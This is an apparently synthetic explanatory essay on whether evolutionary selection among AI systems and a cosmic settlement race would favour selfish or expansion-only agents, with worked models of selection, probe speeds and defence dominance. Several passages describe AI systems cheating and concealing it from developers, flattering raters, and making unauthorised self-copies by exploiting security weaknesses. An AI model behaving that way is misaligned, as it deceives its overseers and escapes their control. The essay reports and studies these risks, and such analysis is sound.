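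Agreements could also end the early period. Tyre said he would be moderately surprised if superintelligences never learned to coordinate well enough to stop wasteful competition. He worried about how much selection would happen before then, as each AI built the next.

Many generations of AIs could pass before preferences become stable, even if that takes little time. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) observed in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that evolution depends on the number of generations rather than the number of years, and that millions or billions of AI generations could fit into a human lifetime. But rapid change leads to selection only if it affects how well AIs compete. If an AI rewrites itself a thousand times an hour without gaining or losing anything relative to its rivals, its preferences may change, but competition hasn't selected among them.

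### What natural selection requires

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection in 1970:

1. **Variation.** Individuals in a population differ from one another.
2. **Inheritance.** Offspring tend to resemble their parents in the traits that affect reproduction.
3. **Differences in reproduction.** Individuals with some traits survive or reproduce more than individuals with others.

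The three conditions for natural selection don't require genes, and Hendrycks argued that AI systems will meet all of them. Different users want different assistants, so there will be many kinds. Developers adapt old models, train new ones on their output, and reuse designs and data that worked, so new systems resemble earlier ones. People copy and imitate some systems more than others.

The *Price equation*, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970, shows how selection changes the average level of a trait:

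Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

Here z is an individual's level of the trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, and a bar means an average. The first term measures whether individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second measures how the trait changes between parent and copy, and is zero if copying is exact.

Suppose 20% of AI systems will cheat when they would benefit. Each cheat leaves 1.2 copies on average, and each honest system leaves one. The covariance between being a cheat and the number of copies left is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032. Dividing this by the average number of copies, 1.04, gives the change in the share of cheats, which rises by about 3 percentage points in one generation, to 23%.

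If developers catch and scrap a quarter of the cheats before copying them, the cheats leave 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9 copies each on average, and their share falls to about 18%. In this example, cheats spread if developers catch fewer than one in six of them and decline if they catch more. Lewontin's conditions (variation, inheritance and a difference in reproduction) hold in both cases, so they establish that selection will happen but don't predict which traits it will favour.

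### Hendrycks's case for selfish machines

Along with that prediction, Hendrycks claims that competition between companies and between armed forces may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development. He also claims that natural selection tends to produce selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. The agent doesn't have to intend this. For example, a lion that kills another male's cubs doesn't know that this helps spread its own genes.

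One of his examples is a company that tells its AI never to break the law, while a less responsible competitor tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can break the law when that helps. It may seldom do so, but it does better when it does, so other companies copy it. Similarly, people will remove an AI that is easy to switch off sooner than one they have come to depend on. An AI that only seems useful may also sell as well as one that is useful.

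Hendrycks believes this process has already begun. Engineers could inspect the explicit rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Later systems learned for themselves and were more capable but much harder to understand. Developers accepted the loss of transparency because they wanted the performance.

Hendrycks argues that humans may be unable to prevent selfishness in AIs by choosing which systems to copy, because they often have little choice. If a developer picks the most competitive system for fear of losing to a rival, the choice is driven by competition, so Hendrycks sees little use in distinguishing human selection from natural selection. Careful developers may build unselfish systems, but those systems can still lose to other people's selfish ones. The strength of this pressure depends on how fast AIs adapt, how many different ones there are,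 and how hard their makers compete.

Even if he is right about behaviour, the original mix of ultimate preferences could survive. An agent that deceives its rivals and seizes their land counts as selfish in his sense, even if it plans to turn everything into gardens later. His argument gives reason to expect the mix to change mainly if early systems can't plan like this. Their ruthlessness would then have to come from what they ultimately want, so agents that want gentler things would lose.

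### Breeding instead of evolution in the wild

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* They accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs meet them too. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by refusing to breed from aggressive ones and often killing them. Biologists usually call animals domesticated when humans control their reproduction, and present AI systems are thoroughly domesticated by that standard, since GPT-5, for example, did not evolve from copies that GPT-4 made of itself and that competed in the wild.

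Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses a broad meaning, which includes breeding, to show that natural selection applies to AI. He then predicts selfishness from what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses which organisms breed. They argue that AI development also differs from typical evolution because engineers make large, deliberate changes and companies borrow ideas from one another instead of keeping separate lineages.

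Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, because the results depend on what the breeders want and how well they can get it. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could do the same with AI.

Hendrycks would say that competition leaves the breeders no choice. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. Passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous, investigators study every accident, and regulators set standards. They make a similar case for nuclear power. They grant that AI can fail in more ways than a reactor and that engineers understand it less well, but breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing anything about DNA.

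An AI that understood how its developers were choosing among systems might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich object that this assumes the AI is already selfish. For selection to create the problem, systems would have to become gradually more selfish and deceptive over many generations without their developers noticing and responding.

Selection can produce concealment without any initial plan to deceive, though, if some cheats happen to be harder to catch. In the earlier example, suppose developers catch a quarter of ordinary cheats but only 5% of a subtler kind. The subtle ones leave 1.2 × 0.95 = 1.14 copies each. If they start at 1% of a population in which everyone else is honest, they become the majority after about 35 generations. Developers can prevent this by improving detection soon enough.

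To make his case, Hendrycks must show that selfish traits bring an advantage big enough to outweigh people's efforts to remove them. Boudry and Friederich must show that humans will keep control of which systems get copied and use it to select against those traits, even when that is expensive. They admit that nobody can predict the future pressures exactly. They also agree with Hendrycks that if superintelligent AIs "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision, selection could make them extremely dangerous.

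Breeders turned wolves into dogs, so domestication does not support the claim that the original mix of preferences survives. If customers prefer telescope-builders to gardeners, developers will make more telescope-builders, and the gardeners will dwindle even if humans stay in control. Both sides of this debate expect strong selection among early AI systems, but they disagree about whether it will favour what helps the systems spread outside human control or what humans want from them.

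Boudry and Friederich also doubt that superintelligences would accept blind selection when they could plan their own improvement. That is a good reason to expect preferences to become more stable, though even perfectly planned successors can grow at different rates.

### Who chooses today

Several kinds of selection already affect AI systems. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model so that its answers score better. Hendrycks warns that this may teach a model to tell the people who score its answers what they want to hear, because they can reward only what they believe to be correct. Developers then decide which models to release and which designs to develop further. Buyers reward some of those choices, and regulators can forbid others or make them expensive.

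Some developers also deliberately and repeatedly vary whole models, and the instructions that guide them, and select among the results. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry counts this as breeding because humans set the tests and decide what to copy.

In a 2026 essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry cites the engineer Eric Drexler's point that selection in AI development acts on a model's internal numbers, design and training, not on whole systems struggling to survive. Boudry adds that a model already in use gains no descendants by deceiving someone. This is true of an individual conversation, but a company that sees customers returning to a flattering model may train the next one to be like it. A model's behaviour can therefore influence later models, though slowly and through human decisions.

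AI systems are also doing more of the work of building AI systems. Anthropic says its Claude models now write much of the company's code. This self-report doesn't show that Claude chooses its successors' preferences. But as AI systems do more of the development work, it becomes harder to assume that humans will keep making every important choice.

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. They worry about a move from the first to the second. According to Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want central and complete human control over the reproduction of AI systems. They also say AI could evolve unusually fast, because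 a system can pass on what it has learned and improve its design deliberately instead of relying on chance mutations.

Boudry replied that the danger was not as close as had been claimed. *Reply to Boudry* (2026) cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit request, or made unauthorised copies by exploiting security weaknesses. It agrees that evolution didn't produce these abilities, but says they could allow uncontrolled evolution to start.

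They also argued that breeding can go wrong because developers judge complicated systems mainly by their outward behaviour. Suppose a model does something disastrous in one situation in a million. A hundred thousand random tests would have only about a 10% chance of revealing it, but the model would do it about 100 times in 100 million conversations. Boudry answered that dog breeders also judged by outward behaviour. That is less reassuring for AI, because a breeder's worst mistake usually affects a few dogs and their owners, while developers can deploy the same model almost everywhere at once.

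There is no agreed way to tell when AIs have stopped being bred by people and started evolving in the wild. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, say that regulators need measurable thresholds, and propose assessing how readily an AI and the system around it can evolve. Without such a measure, it would also be hard to tell how many generations of selection had already happened.

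### Evidence from present models

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran evolutionary tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate, but each can gain in a given round by betraying the other. Language models played against one another and against classic strategies such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first, then copies the opponent's last move. Strategies that scored well gained more copies in the next phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros also varied how likely a match was to end after each round.

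The models generally survived, and sometimes spread. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and punished betrayal. OpenAI's models cooperated much more, and did very badly in hostile conditions. Anthropic's Claude was the most forgiving. In nearly 32,000 written explanations, the models reasoned about how long the match would last and what the opponent might do.

So differences between models from different companies can affect which of them spread, at least in a game. But the experimenters chose the payoffs, assigned the models the goal of scoring points, and did the copying. No model modified itself or built a successor. The results therefore can't show whether a superintelligence with gentle preferences would be stuck with a gentle strategy, as OpenAI's models seemed to be, or would switch to a ruthless one when it had to.

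It's also unclear whether current models have preferences that selection could act on. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether a single ranking could explain their choices. Larger, more capable models chose more consistently. Some of the implied values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American ones.

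Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, questioned this kind of result. They found that models' answers to questions about values change with the format, and that forcing a model to pick a side can make it appear to have a preference it doesn't express when allowed to be neutral. A consistent ranking of hypothetical outcomes also doesn't show that a model would work towards the ones it ranks highly if nobody asked it to.

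Boudry goes further and denies that present systems have any drives of their own, since a chatbot does nothing when nobody is using it. *Instrumental succession*, a 2026 paper, similarly argues that models that seem to protect themselves are more plausibly imitating humans in their training data. This distinction matters a great deal for what such a model would do if it controlled a galaxy, but less for selection. Selection can spread an imitated habit as easily as one that comes from a real drive, if the habit helps and later models inherit it.

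Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' preferences grew more alike as the models became more capable. If that trend continued, competition would have less variation to act on, and superintelligences' initial preferences would depend heavily on what their training had in common. But all these models learned from similar human writing, so the trend may be weak evidence about superintelligences that train their successors on something else.

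## Does the race to settle space reward agents that value only expansion?

Even after agents' preferences stop changing, their shares of resources can still change as they spread through space. Whoever reaches an empty star first can use its resources to launch the next ships, so a small lead may grow over thousands of jumps. The agent best suited to such a race might be an *expansion-only agent*, which values only growth and has no later use for anything it gains. Several writers call such agents locusts.

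### Hanson's frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson pictured space as a desert dotted with oases, such as stars. A probe, which he called a seed, lands at an oasis and builds a colony that later launches its own seeds. The colony chooses how long to grow before launching them, how far and how fast to send them, and how many resources to put into toughening them for the trip.

Hanson assumed that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever lands first. He also assumed that colonies act independently, that technology has stopped improving, and that colonists' values vary enough for selection to favour some over others. The race in his model has gone on long enough for selection to determine what happens at the frontier.

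The expected number of a colony's seeds that survive the journey is

G = R / (C × A),

where R is the resources the colony has built up, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive on average. The leading edge belongs to the lineage that covers the most distance per year while keeping G at 1 or more. A lineage with G above 1 has survivors to spare, so it could launch a little sooner or fly a little farther, lose some of the extra seeds, and pull ahead. At a stable leading edge, G is therefore exactly 1, and only one seed from each colony survives on average.

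Suppose every colony grows for 100 years and then launches 1,024 seeds at half the speed of light, and half of the remaining seeds fail every 10 light-years. If the seeds fly 90 light-years, two survive, and the number of colonies doubles every 280 years. If they fly 100 light-years, only one survives, and each generation takes 300 years. But the longer jumps move the frontier 0.333 light-years a year instead of 0.321. After a million years, the lineage that makes longer jumps is about 12,000 light-years ahead, even though it never grew in number.

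A frontier colony in this model puts nearly everything it has into the next jump. Hanson found that colonists in a steadily moving wave would wait as long as necessary for a return that kept up with the wave, but would value a return less the further it fell behind. The wave uses up resources that support fast growth and leaves those that take too long to exploit, which Hanson compared to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the trunks.

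Slower colonists might use what the first wave leaves behind. Hanson admitted that he had hardly considered later waves with different preferences. He estimated that a second wave travelling at 79% of the speed of the first would cover about half as much volume. Colonists who can use slow-growing resources could therefore end up with a great deal even if they never lead the race.

### Who stays behind

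Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, also considered the regions behind the frontier, which will eventually make up most of the settled volume. A lineage can stay competitive for a long time even if it occasionally leaves a few colonists at an oasis that has fallen far behind the frontier. Selection works only weakly against this, because the resources are tiny and had little chance of helping anyone catch up.

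The few colonists who stay behind the frontier develop their oasis, send seeds to deserted ones nearby, and soon fill the region. Hanson assumed that even a moderately developed oasis can hold off invaders, so the first settlers to stay keep what they have. Who owns a region long after the wave has passed then depends on each group's share of the frontier when the wave went by and on how often the group left settlers behind.

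For example, suppose gardeners make up 20% of the frontier and leave settlers at one oasis in ten, while telescope-builders make up 80% and leave settlers at one in a hundred. Multiplying each group's share of the frontier by its settlement rate gives 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for gardeners and 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 for telescope-builders, so gardeners end up with about 71% of the region. An expansion-only agent that never leaves settlers behind gets none of the region, however much of the frontier it holds.

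This weakens the case that selection at the frontier determines long-run outcomes, but it doesn't restore the initial mix of preferences. Hanson thought the habit of leaving settlers behind might depend on arbitrary details of how colonists' behaviour is encoded. He also thought that one or two colonists determined to win no matter what could shape the whole frontier, given enough generations. He gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now.

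### Racing first and planting later

In his 2012 reply, Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. One wants to fill the star systems it settles with people living happy lives, and the other only wants to expand as fast as possible. He argued that the first would be almost exactly as competitive as the second.

1. **The instructions take up almost no room.** Any probe needs an AI, star maps and a vast library of technical knowledge. Instructions to create happy lives later might add one part in a billion to the stored information.
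2. **They hardly slow the probe.** Information is a small part of a probe's mass, most of which goes on things like engines, fuel, shielding and manufacturing equipment. The extra instructions might reduce its speed by one part in a trillion. When the expansion-only probes have travelled 10 billion light-years, the others are 0.01 light-years behind. Meteorite impacts and differences in the distance between stars would matter far more.
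3. **The spending can wait.** Both civilisations can race at nearly full speed to the farthest galaxies they can reach. Only then does the first one start to create happy lives. Its probes don't even need a full description of a happy life, because their instructions could simply be to obey orders that follow behind the frontier.
4. **The race ends.** The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so selection has only a limited distance over which to work.

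Shulman also expected wasteful burning to decline as the race went on. Dismantling a star system to give one rocket a tiny chance of catching the frontier makes some sense when billions of galaxies lie ahead, but less when few are left. The first civilisation has no reason to burn the last galaxies it reaches.

Hanson largely agreed in the comments. He wrote that agents that control much of the initial frontier can control much of what remains unburnt if they compete as aggressively as everyone else and wait until each oasis is too far behind to help, but he said this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

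### Where the race ends

The distance that a traveller setting out today could ever cover at the speed of light is

R_max = ∫ dt / a(t), from now to the end of time,

where a(t) describes how much the universe has stretched. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) puts this at about 16.6 billion light-years, measured by today's distances. Slower travellers cover proportionally less if they keep restoring their speed along the way.

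The limit on reach can make a small speed penalty almost irrelevant. If two agents start at the same moment a distance d apart, and one is slower by a small fraction ε, the places the slower agent reaches first form a ball about d/ε across. The faster agent gets everything outside it. If they start 10 light-years apart and the penalty is one part in a trillion, the ball is 10 trillion light-years across. That is about 300 times the width of the reachable universe, so the two agents divide the reachable space almost equally.

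If the universe were endless and agents could go on settling it forever, the faster agent would surround the slower one and keep expanding. The slower agent would still hold an enormous ball of territory, but its share of all settled space would fall towards zero, however small the penalty. Shulman's reply would then fail.

The limit isn't certain. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), a horizon of this kind exists only if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. *Mapping the Cosmological Expansion* (2008) describes other possibilities, including an expansion that slows because the dark energy driving the acceleration fades. The race could then run much farther, but a penalty of one part in a trillion would still matter only after trillions of light-years.

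### Burning a galaxy for speed

Gardeners may be slowed down more by their reluctance to burn galaxies than by the storage space for a few instructions. In Carlsmith's harder version of the problem, an agent arrives in a new galaxy and can burn all of it to reach the next one about 1% faster. An agent that values only expansion would do so, but one that wants to use galaxies, even for paperclips, has a reason to refuse.

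Suppose a gardener and an expansion-only agent hold galaxies a million light-years apart, and both can travel at nearly the speed of light. If the gardener refuses to burn its galaxy, the d/ε rule gives these results:

| Speed gained by burning a galaxy | Width of the region the gardener reaches first | Its share of the reachable universe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 million light-years | about 3 parts in 100 million |
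| 0.1% | 1 billion | 0.003% |
| 0.01% | 10 billion | 3% |
| 0.001% | 100 billion, mostly out of reach | 44% |
| 0.0001% | 1 trillion, mostly out of reach | 49% |

A gain of 1% would be ruinous for the gardener, and a gain of one part in a million would hardly matter.

But in the first case, a gardener that cares about the total number of gardens would burn one galaxy to avoid losing half of the reachable universe. Even if both agents had to burn every galaxy they used as a launching point, they could spare those near the limit, since nothing reachable lies beyond them. The outermost tenth of the reachable distance contains 27% of the volume, so the gardener's half would still include about 13% of the reachable universe. The gardener would lose a great deal to waste, but not because its rival was more willing to race.

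The gardener should refuse to burn a galaxy only when doing so would gain it less than a galaxy's worth of resources, whereas an expansion-only agent would burn the galaxy for any gain. The difference between them therefore depends on how many opportunities there are to burn a large amount of resources for a small gain.

### How much speed can an agent buy?

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, worked out what very fast settlement would require. Suppose a civilisation turns a fraction f of its launch resources into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to accelerate them. Their speed is then

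v = c√(1 − f²),

where c is the speed of light. Burning half of the resources gives 86.6% of light speed, burning 90% gives 99.5%, and burning 99% gives 99.995%. After that, no amount of extra fuel can make the probes faster by more than one part in 20,000.

Launching the probes would take far less than a whole galaxy's resources. By Sandberg's figures, the mass of one solar system could send more than 5 million kilograms of probes towards every star in the reachable universe at about 96% of light speed. He also considered a speed at which radiation left over from the Big Bang would start to create particles when it hit the probe. Reaching that speed would take at most 100 million times the resources of a solar system, or about 1% of a galaxy with ten billion stars. If a gardener used this much, its probes would travel so close to light speed that using the other 99% would gain it practically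 nothing.

Dust and gas may limit all agents to lower speeds. Near light speed, hitting a grain of dust causes an explosion, and the thin gas between the stars acts like a beam of radiation. A one-metre cubic probe would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed, while a long, thin one could get to about 99.995%. Heavier probes can withstand larger grains, so agents could also use more resources to reach higher speeds. But each doubling of a probe's mass cuts the remaining gap to light speed to about a quarter of its previous size, so the speed gained by adding mass also shrinks quickly.

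Sandberg concluded that the resources spent on speed would be very small compared with the space that settlers could reach, with two exceptions. An agent might need huge numbers of probes to get even one through a dangerous stretch of space. Or rivals already at the speed limit might launch extra probes to improve their chances of arriving first.

A lottery suits an agent that doesn't mind burning everything. Take Dai's model of two agents that each own half a galaxy and win new territory in proportion to what they burn, but let one of them be an expansion-only agent that burns its entire half. If the new territory is worth P galaxies and the gardener burns a, the gardener finishes with

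(0.5 − a) + P × a/(a + 0.5).

When P is 0.5 or less, the gardener does best by burning nothing, and it wins none of the new territory. When P is 1, it does best by burning about 0.21 of a galaxy, which wins it 29% of the territory. When P is 2 or more, it burns its whole half, as its rival does, and they split the territory equally. The expansion-only agent's advantage is therefore greatest when there is little left to win, and it disappears once P reaches 2.

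Selection also depends on how many jumps colonists make. At 100 light-years a jump, Hanson's colonists would need 166 million generations to cover 16.6 billion light-years, which gives selection many generations to act. *Relativistic Colonization* recounts that Stuart Armstrong and Sandberg had argued that one solar system could send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy, so most of the distance would take a single generation. Hanson's 2008 chapter assumed that no seed can travel a million light-years quickly and reliably in one voyage, so the two accounts differ mainly over what probes can survive.

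Slower probes gain more from stopping. At half the speed of light, a probe that stops every billion years to restore its speed gets 86% farther than one that coasts all the way, because cosmic expansion gradually slows a coasting probe. Even so, stopping every billion years allows far fewer generations than stopping every few stars.

### Why bargaining may not help

Carlsmith argues that no agreement to slow down is possible with an agent that values only expansion. This applies most clearly to an agent that enjoys consuming resources as fast as possible. An agent that wants only to hold the frontier has no use for the resources it leaves behind, so it might give them to gardeners in return for help with the next jump. But it still wouldn't slow down to preserve a galaxy.

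Agents that value only expansion may be rare to begin with. Shulman doubted that many people would support a huge project to launch probes that only make more probes, when they could launch ones that provide protection, scientific information or something else they value. Carlsmith conceded that it was a little unfair to choose his gardener's opponent from every imaginable value system. But he thought there might be a gradual pull toward valuing only expansion, since an agent that comes to value power for its own sake may gain a small advantage long before power is all it values.

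One reader who commented on Carlsmith's talk estimated that leaving expansion-only agents unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. The reader thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that whoever reached resources first could easily defend them, and assumed that expansion-only agents would destroy most of the value in the remaining 20% of cases. The reader added that serious precautions would be necessary if defence was not that easy, or while nobody knew whether it was.

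The 20% estimate is one person's rough judgement, and it mostly concerns attacks on territory that somebody already holds. It doesn't cover a race in which agents that value only expansion reach most galaxies first. If defence is easy, winning that race matters even more, because nobody can take the galaxies back. The estimate is therefore reasonable only if burning more resources adds little speed, as Sandberg's calculations suggest.

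### The advantage of starting ahead

Even without expansion-only agents, a race may not preserve the initial shares. Sandberg considered two groups that launch from the same place with full knowledge of each other's plans. The group with more resources can send the same probes to the same destinations, use its extra resources to make them slightly faster, and arrive first everywhere. If gardeners start with 70% of the resources and telescope-builders with 30%, the gardeners' larger initial share wins them everything.

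The poorer group can win if the richer one plans badly. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources heads straight for a destination 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. Its rival would take 361 years to get there directly, but only 214 if it first gathers resources from nearby stars. This plan fails if the rival gathers for less than seven years or more than forty. The richer group could have used the same plan, so its mistake was to rush. An expansion-only agent that always took the next jump as soon as possible would make the same mistake.

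Once both groups can reach the same top speed, an early launch may guarantee victory even against a group with more resources. If they start from the same planet, the group that launches a year later arrives everywhere a year later. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk warned that this could penalise people who want to think before they act. The danger is much smaller if the groups already hold galaxies a million light-years apart, because either could wait a thousand years and still be first to reach almost all of the galaxies nearer to it than to the other.

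Shulman's probes could also leave at once and wait for orders, but some would be too far away for the orders to reach them. If the gardener sent probes in every direction at nearly light speed and thought for a billion years before sending orders, the orders would never reach roughly the outermost sixth of the volume they could reach. The same limit applies to rules about how to behave. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* calculates that even if a civilisation expands at only 26% of light speed, half of its final territory will never be able to send a signal home. Sandberg therefore warned that bad rules, or none at all, could still lead to major waste if settlers lost contact before anyone fixed the problem.

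### If others are already expanding

Meeting aliens could end the race long before the limits of the universe do. If new civilisations appear at a rate λ per unit of space and time, Sandberg estimated that their territories start to meet at a distance of roughly λ^(−1/3), in matching units. A civilisation that wants to arrive first should aim mainly for that distance, because nearer space contains relatively little and others will probably have claimed space much farther out. If civilisations are rare enough, they never meet, and settlers compete only with others from home.

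Distant aliens would gain little by being slightly faster. Suppose two civilisations start at the same time, 4 billion light-years apart, and one travels 1% slower. They meet about 10 million light-years on the slower one's side of the halfway point. If similar rivals surrounded the slower civilisation, it would lose about 1.5% of its volume. Gardeners and telescope-builders on the same planet could therefore agree to burn less and travel slightly slower without losing much to outsiders. Starting early matters more. A civilisation with a head start of a billion years, travelling at nearly the speed of light, would gain about half a billion light-years along the line between it and its rival.

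Banning expansion-only agents on Earth would not stop alien ones. Asked about this after his talk, Carlsmith said a civilisation meeting fully grown agents of this kind would lose to them or get caught in an arms race. He guessed that life is so rare that no aliens are within reach. If he is wrong and aliens take half the space that settlers from Earth could otherwise reach, the mix of preferences on Earth can determine at most what happens in the other half.

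## Would holdings become secure once the race is over?

Once every reachable galaxy has an owner, an agent can gain territory only from another agent. If gardeners hold 40% by then and telescope-builders 60%, those shares will last only if something stops each group from taking the other's territory. Someone could enforce property rights. Technology could make territory much easier to hold than to take, a state called *defence dominance*. Or every agent might be able to ruin any attacker, which would deter them all from starting a war.

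### What could end competitive pressure

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls a future *evolutionary* if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and usually won fights over territory. Early farmers were worse fed and had more diseases, but a band that refused to farm risked losing its land to neighbours that did.

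Assadi argues that only three things could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban competitive practices that people don't want. Strong coordination among many powers could do the same without a government. Or a strong defensive advantage could let each community ignore its competitors. This gives a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage),

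where each probability assumes that the safeguards before it are missing. Someone who puts all three at 50% should give an evolutionary future at least a 12.5% chance. To get the bound below 1%, they would have to be nearly 80% confident of each safeguard.

The bound holds only if an evolutionary future is inevitable without the safeguards, which might not be true for superintelligences. If the strategy-stealing assumption holds for them, they could compete for a very long time without changing the mix of preferences. Assadi's argument is strongest where some preferences put their holders at a lasting disadvantage.

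He cites a long trend towards larger organisations as evidence for a future world government. Single cells came before animals and animal societies, and bands of hunters came before cities, empires and a connected world economy. Countries could hand over power gradually, or one could conquer the rest. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even one that lasted a million years would span only a tiny part of the time left to life on Earth.

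His precedent for a defensive advantage is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where some islanders still live by hunting and gathering. Farmers couldn't reach the most isolated islanders until ships improved, so the example also shows that new technology can remove such protection. Even a permanent advantage might help only agents willing to compete hard now and wait a very long time for what they want.

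### Who would enforce property rights?

Enforcement doesn't always need a central authority. Assadi describes how the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, agreed in the 1970s to limit licences and divide the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for their starting spots, moved along by one each day, and policed the system themselves. Self-policing would be much harder between galaxies, because news that an agent in Andromeda had broken an agreement would take 2.5 million years to reach the Milky Way.

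Rational agents can also fail to reach a deal that would leave all of them better off. A country may be unable to prove how strong it is without showing its enemy how to defeat it. Or two countries may agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war, but the weaker one can't safely hand over 60% of the disputed land, because its rival would then be stronger and could demand more.

Technology might help with both problems. Cryptography can sometimes let an agent prove one fact without revealing anything else. Agents could put down deposits that they would lose if they cheated, or jointly build "treaty bots", machines that enforce an agreement by themselves. Some writers expect AIs to show one another their code and prove that they will keep their promises.

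Assadi doubts that anyone should be confident that holdings would become secure once the race is over, citing a programming contest among other reasons. Entrants in the 2015 Underhanded C Contest had to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that looked correct to expert readers but secretly gave false results. The winning program changed how much data the inspection compared, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. Hiding a loophole in a huge neural network might be even easier, because nobody can read its numbers as they would read a short program.

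The philosopher William MacAskill is more optimistic in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He suggests that two countries could make all their military and police machines uphold the same treaty. Each country would need to check that the other's machines would do this, which would require a much better understanding of neural networks than anyone has today. A hidden flaw, a secret army or a powerful outsider that never signed could still undo the arrangement.

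### What an attack has to cost

A simple model shows how strong a defensive advantage small holders need. An agent with holdings h spends d of them on defence. To take the remaining h − d, an attacker must spend k times as much as the defender did, and it doesn't get that outlay back. Attacking is therefore profitable only if kd is less than h − d. The holder is safe from anyone seeking a profit once it spends

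d = h / (k + 1).

If k is 9, a tenth of a holder's resources is enough to protect it from profit-seekers. This fraction is the same for holdings of any size, so small holders can be just as safe from profit-seekers as large ones.

Size matters if the attacker doesn't care about profit. An agent with a share s of all resources can survive a united attack by everyone else only if ks is at least 1 − s, even if it spends everything on defence, so the smallest share that can survive is again 1/(k + 1). If k is 9, an agent with 10% of all resources could just hold out against the other 90%, but one with 1% couldn't.

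Defenders can also threaten to destroy what the attacker wants. If the holder would burn a fraction q of the prize before losing it, the spending needed to make an attack unprofitable falls to (1 − q)h / (k + 1 − q):

| Attacker's outlay per unit of defence (k) | Defence spending needed | Spending needed if the holder would burn 90% of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
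| 9 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.1% |

A threat to destroy one's own holdings can deter an attacker only if the attacker believes it. A superintelligence that loves its orchids may be unwilling to burn them, and the threat would not deter an attacker that wants them destroyed.

The model also assumes that an attacking force is used up in the attack. Suppose k is 20 and an agent divides its holdings and defences equally among ten star systems. If each attack uses up the attacking force, the agent needs to spend about 5% on defence. If the same force can take all ten systems in turn without losses, the agent needs to spend a third. A high k at each border may therefore not protect an agent with scattered territory.

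### War between galaxies

Physics could make k very high between galaxies. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, each home to a civilisation that can use its whole galaxy's energy and has nothing important left to invent. He concludes that an attacker would have to use far more resources than a prepared defender and would probably lose more than it gained. He adds that he isn't a physicist and could easily be wrong about specific points.

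In *War in space*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin explains the main weapons in Millidge's analysis. The first is a laser powered by an entire galaxy, which might deliver 10^35 watts to a planet-sized target. By Wiblin's figures, that would blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. The target would get no warning, because nothing travels faster than the beam. But the attacker would see its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker could therefore hit a star, whose path is predictable, but not a habitat that had been changing course at random.

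An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, objects that the beam would spread too much. The radius of the spot is about

r = 1.22 × λL/D,

where λ is the light's wavelength, L is the distance and D is the width of the source. With a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre, a source 1,000 kilometres wide would produce a spot about 29 million kilometres in radius at Andromeda's distance. The critique says that hitting a target a few hundred kilometres across would take a source at least 100 billion kilometres wide. But its own formula gives only about 100 million kilometres for a spot 300 kilometres in radius. That is less than the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so an array around a single star might be wide enough if all its parts could work together precisely.

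Attackers could also fire projectiles that steer towards moving targets. These are slower than light, so the defender can see them coming. If a projectile crosses D light-years at a fraction v of the speed of light, the longest possible warning in years is

W = D(1/v − 1).

A defender would have up to about 280,000 years of warning if a projectile came from Andromeda at 90% of light speed. A small push could make the projectile miss, so the defender wouldn't have to destroy it.

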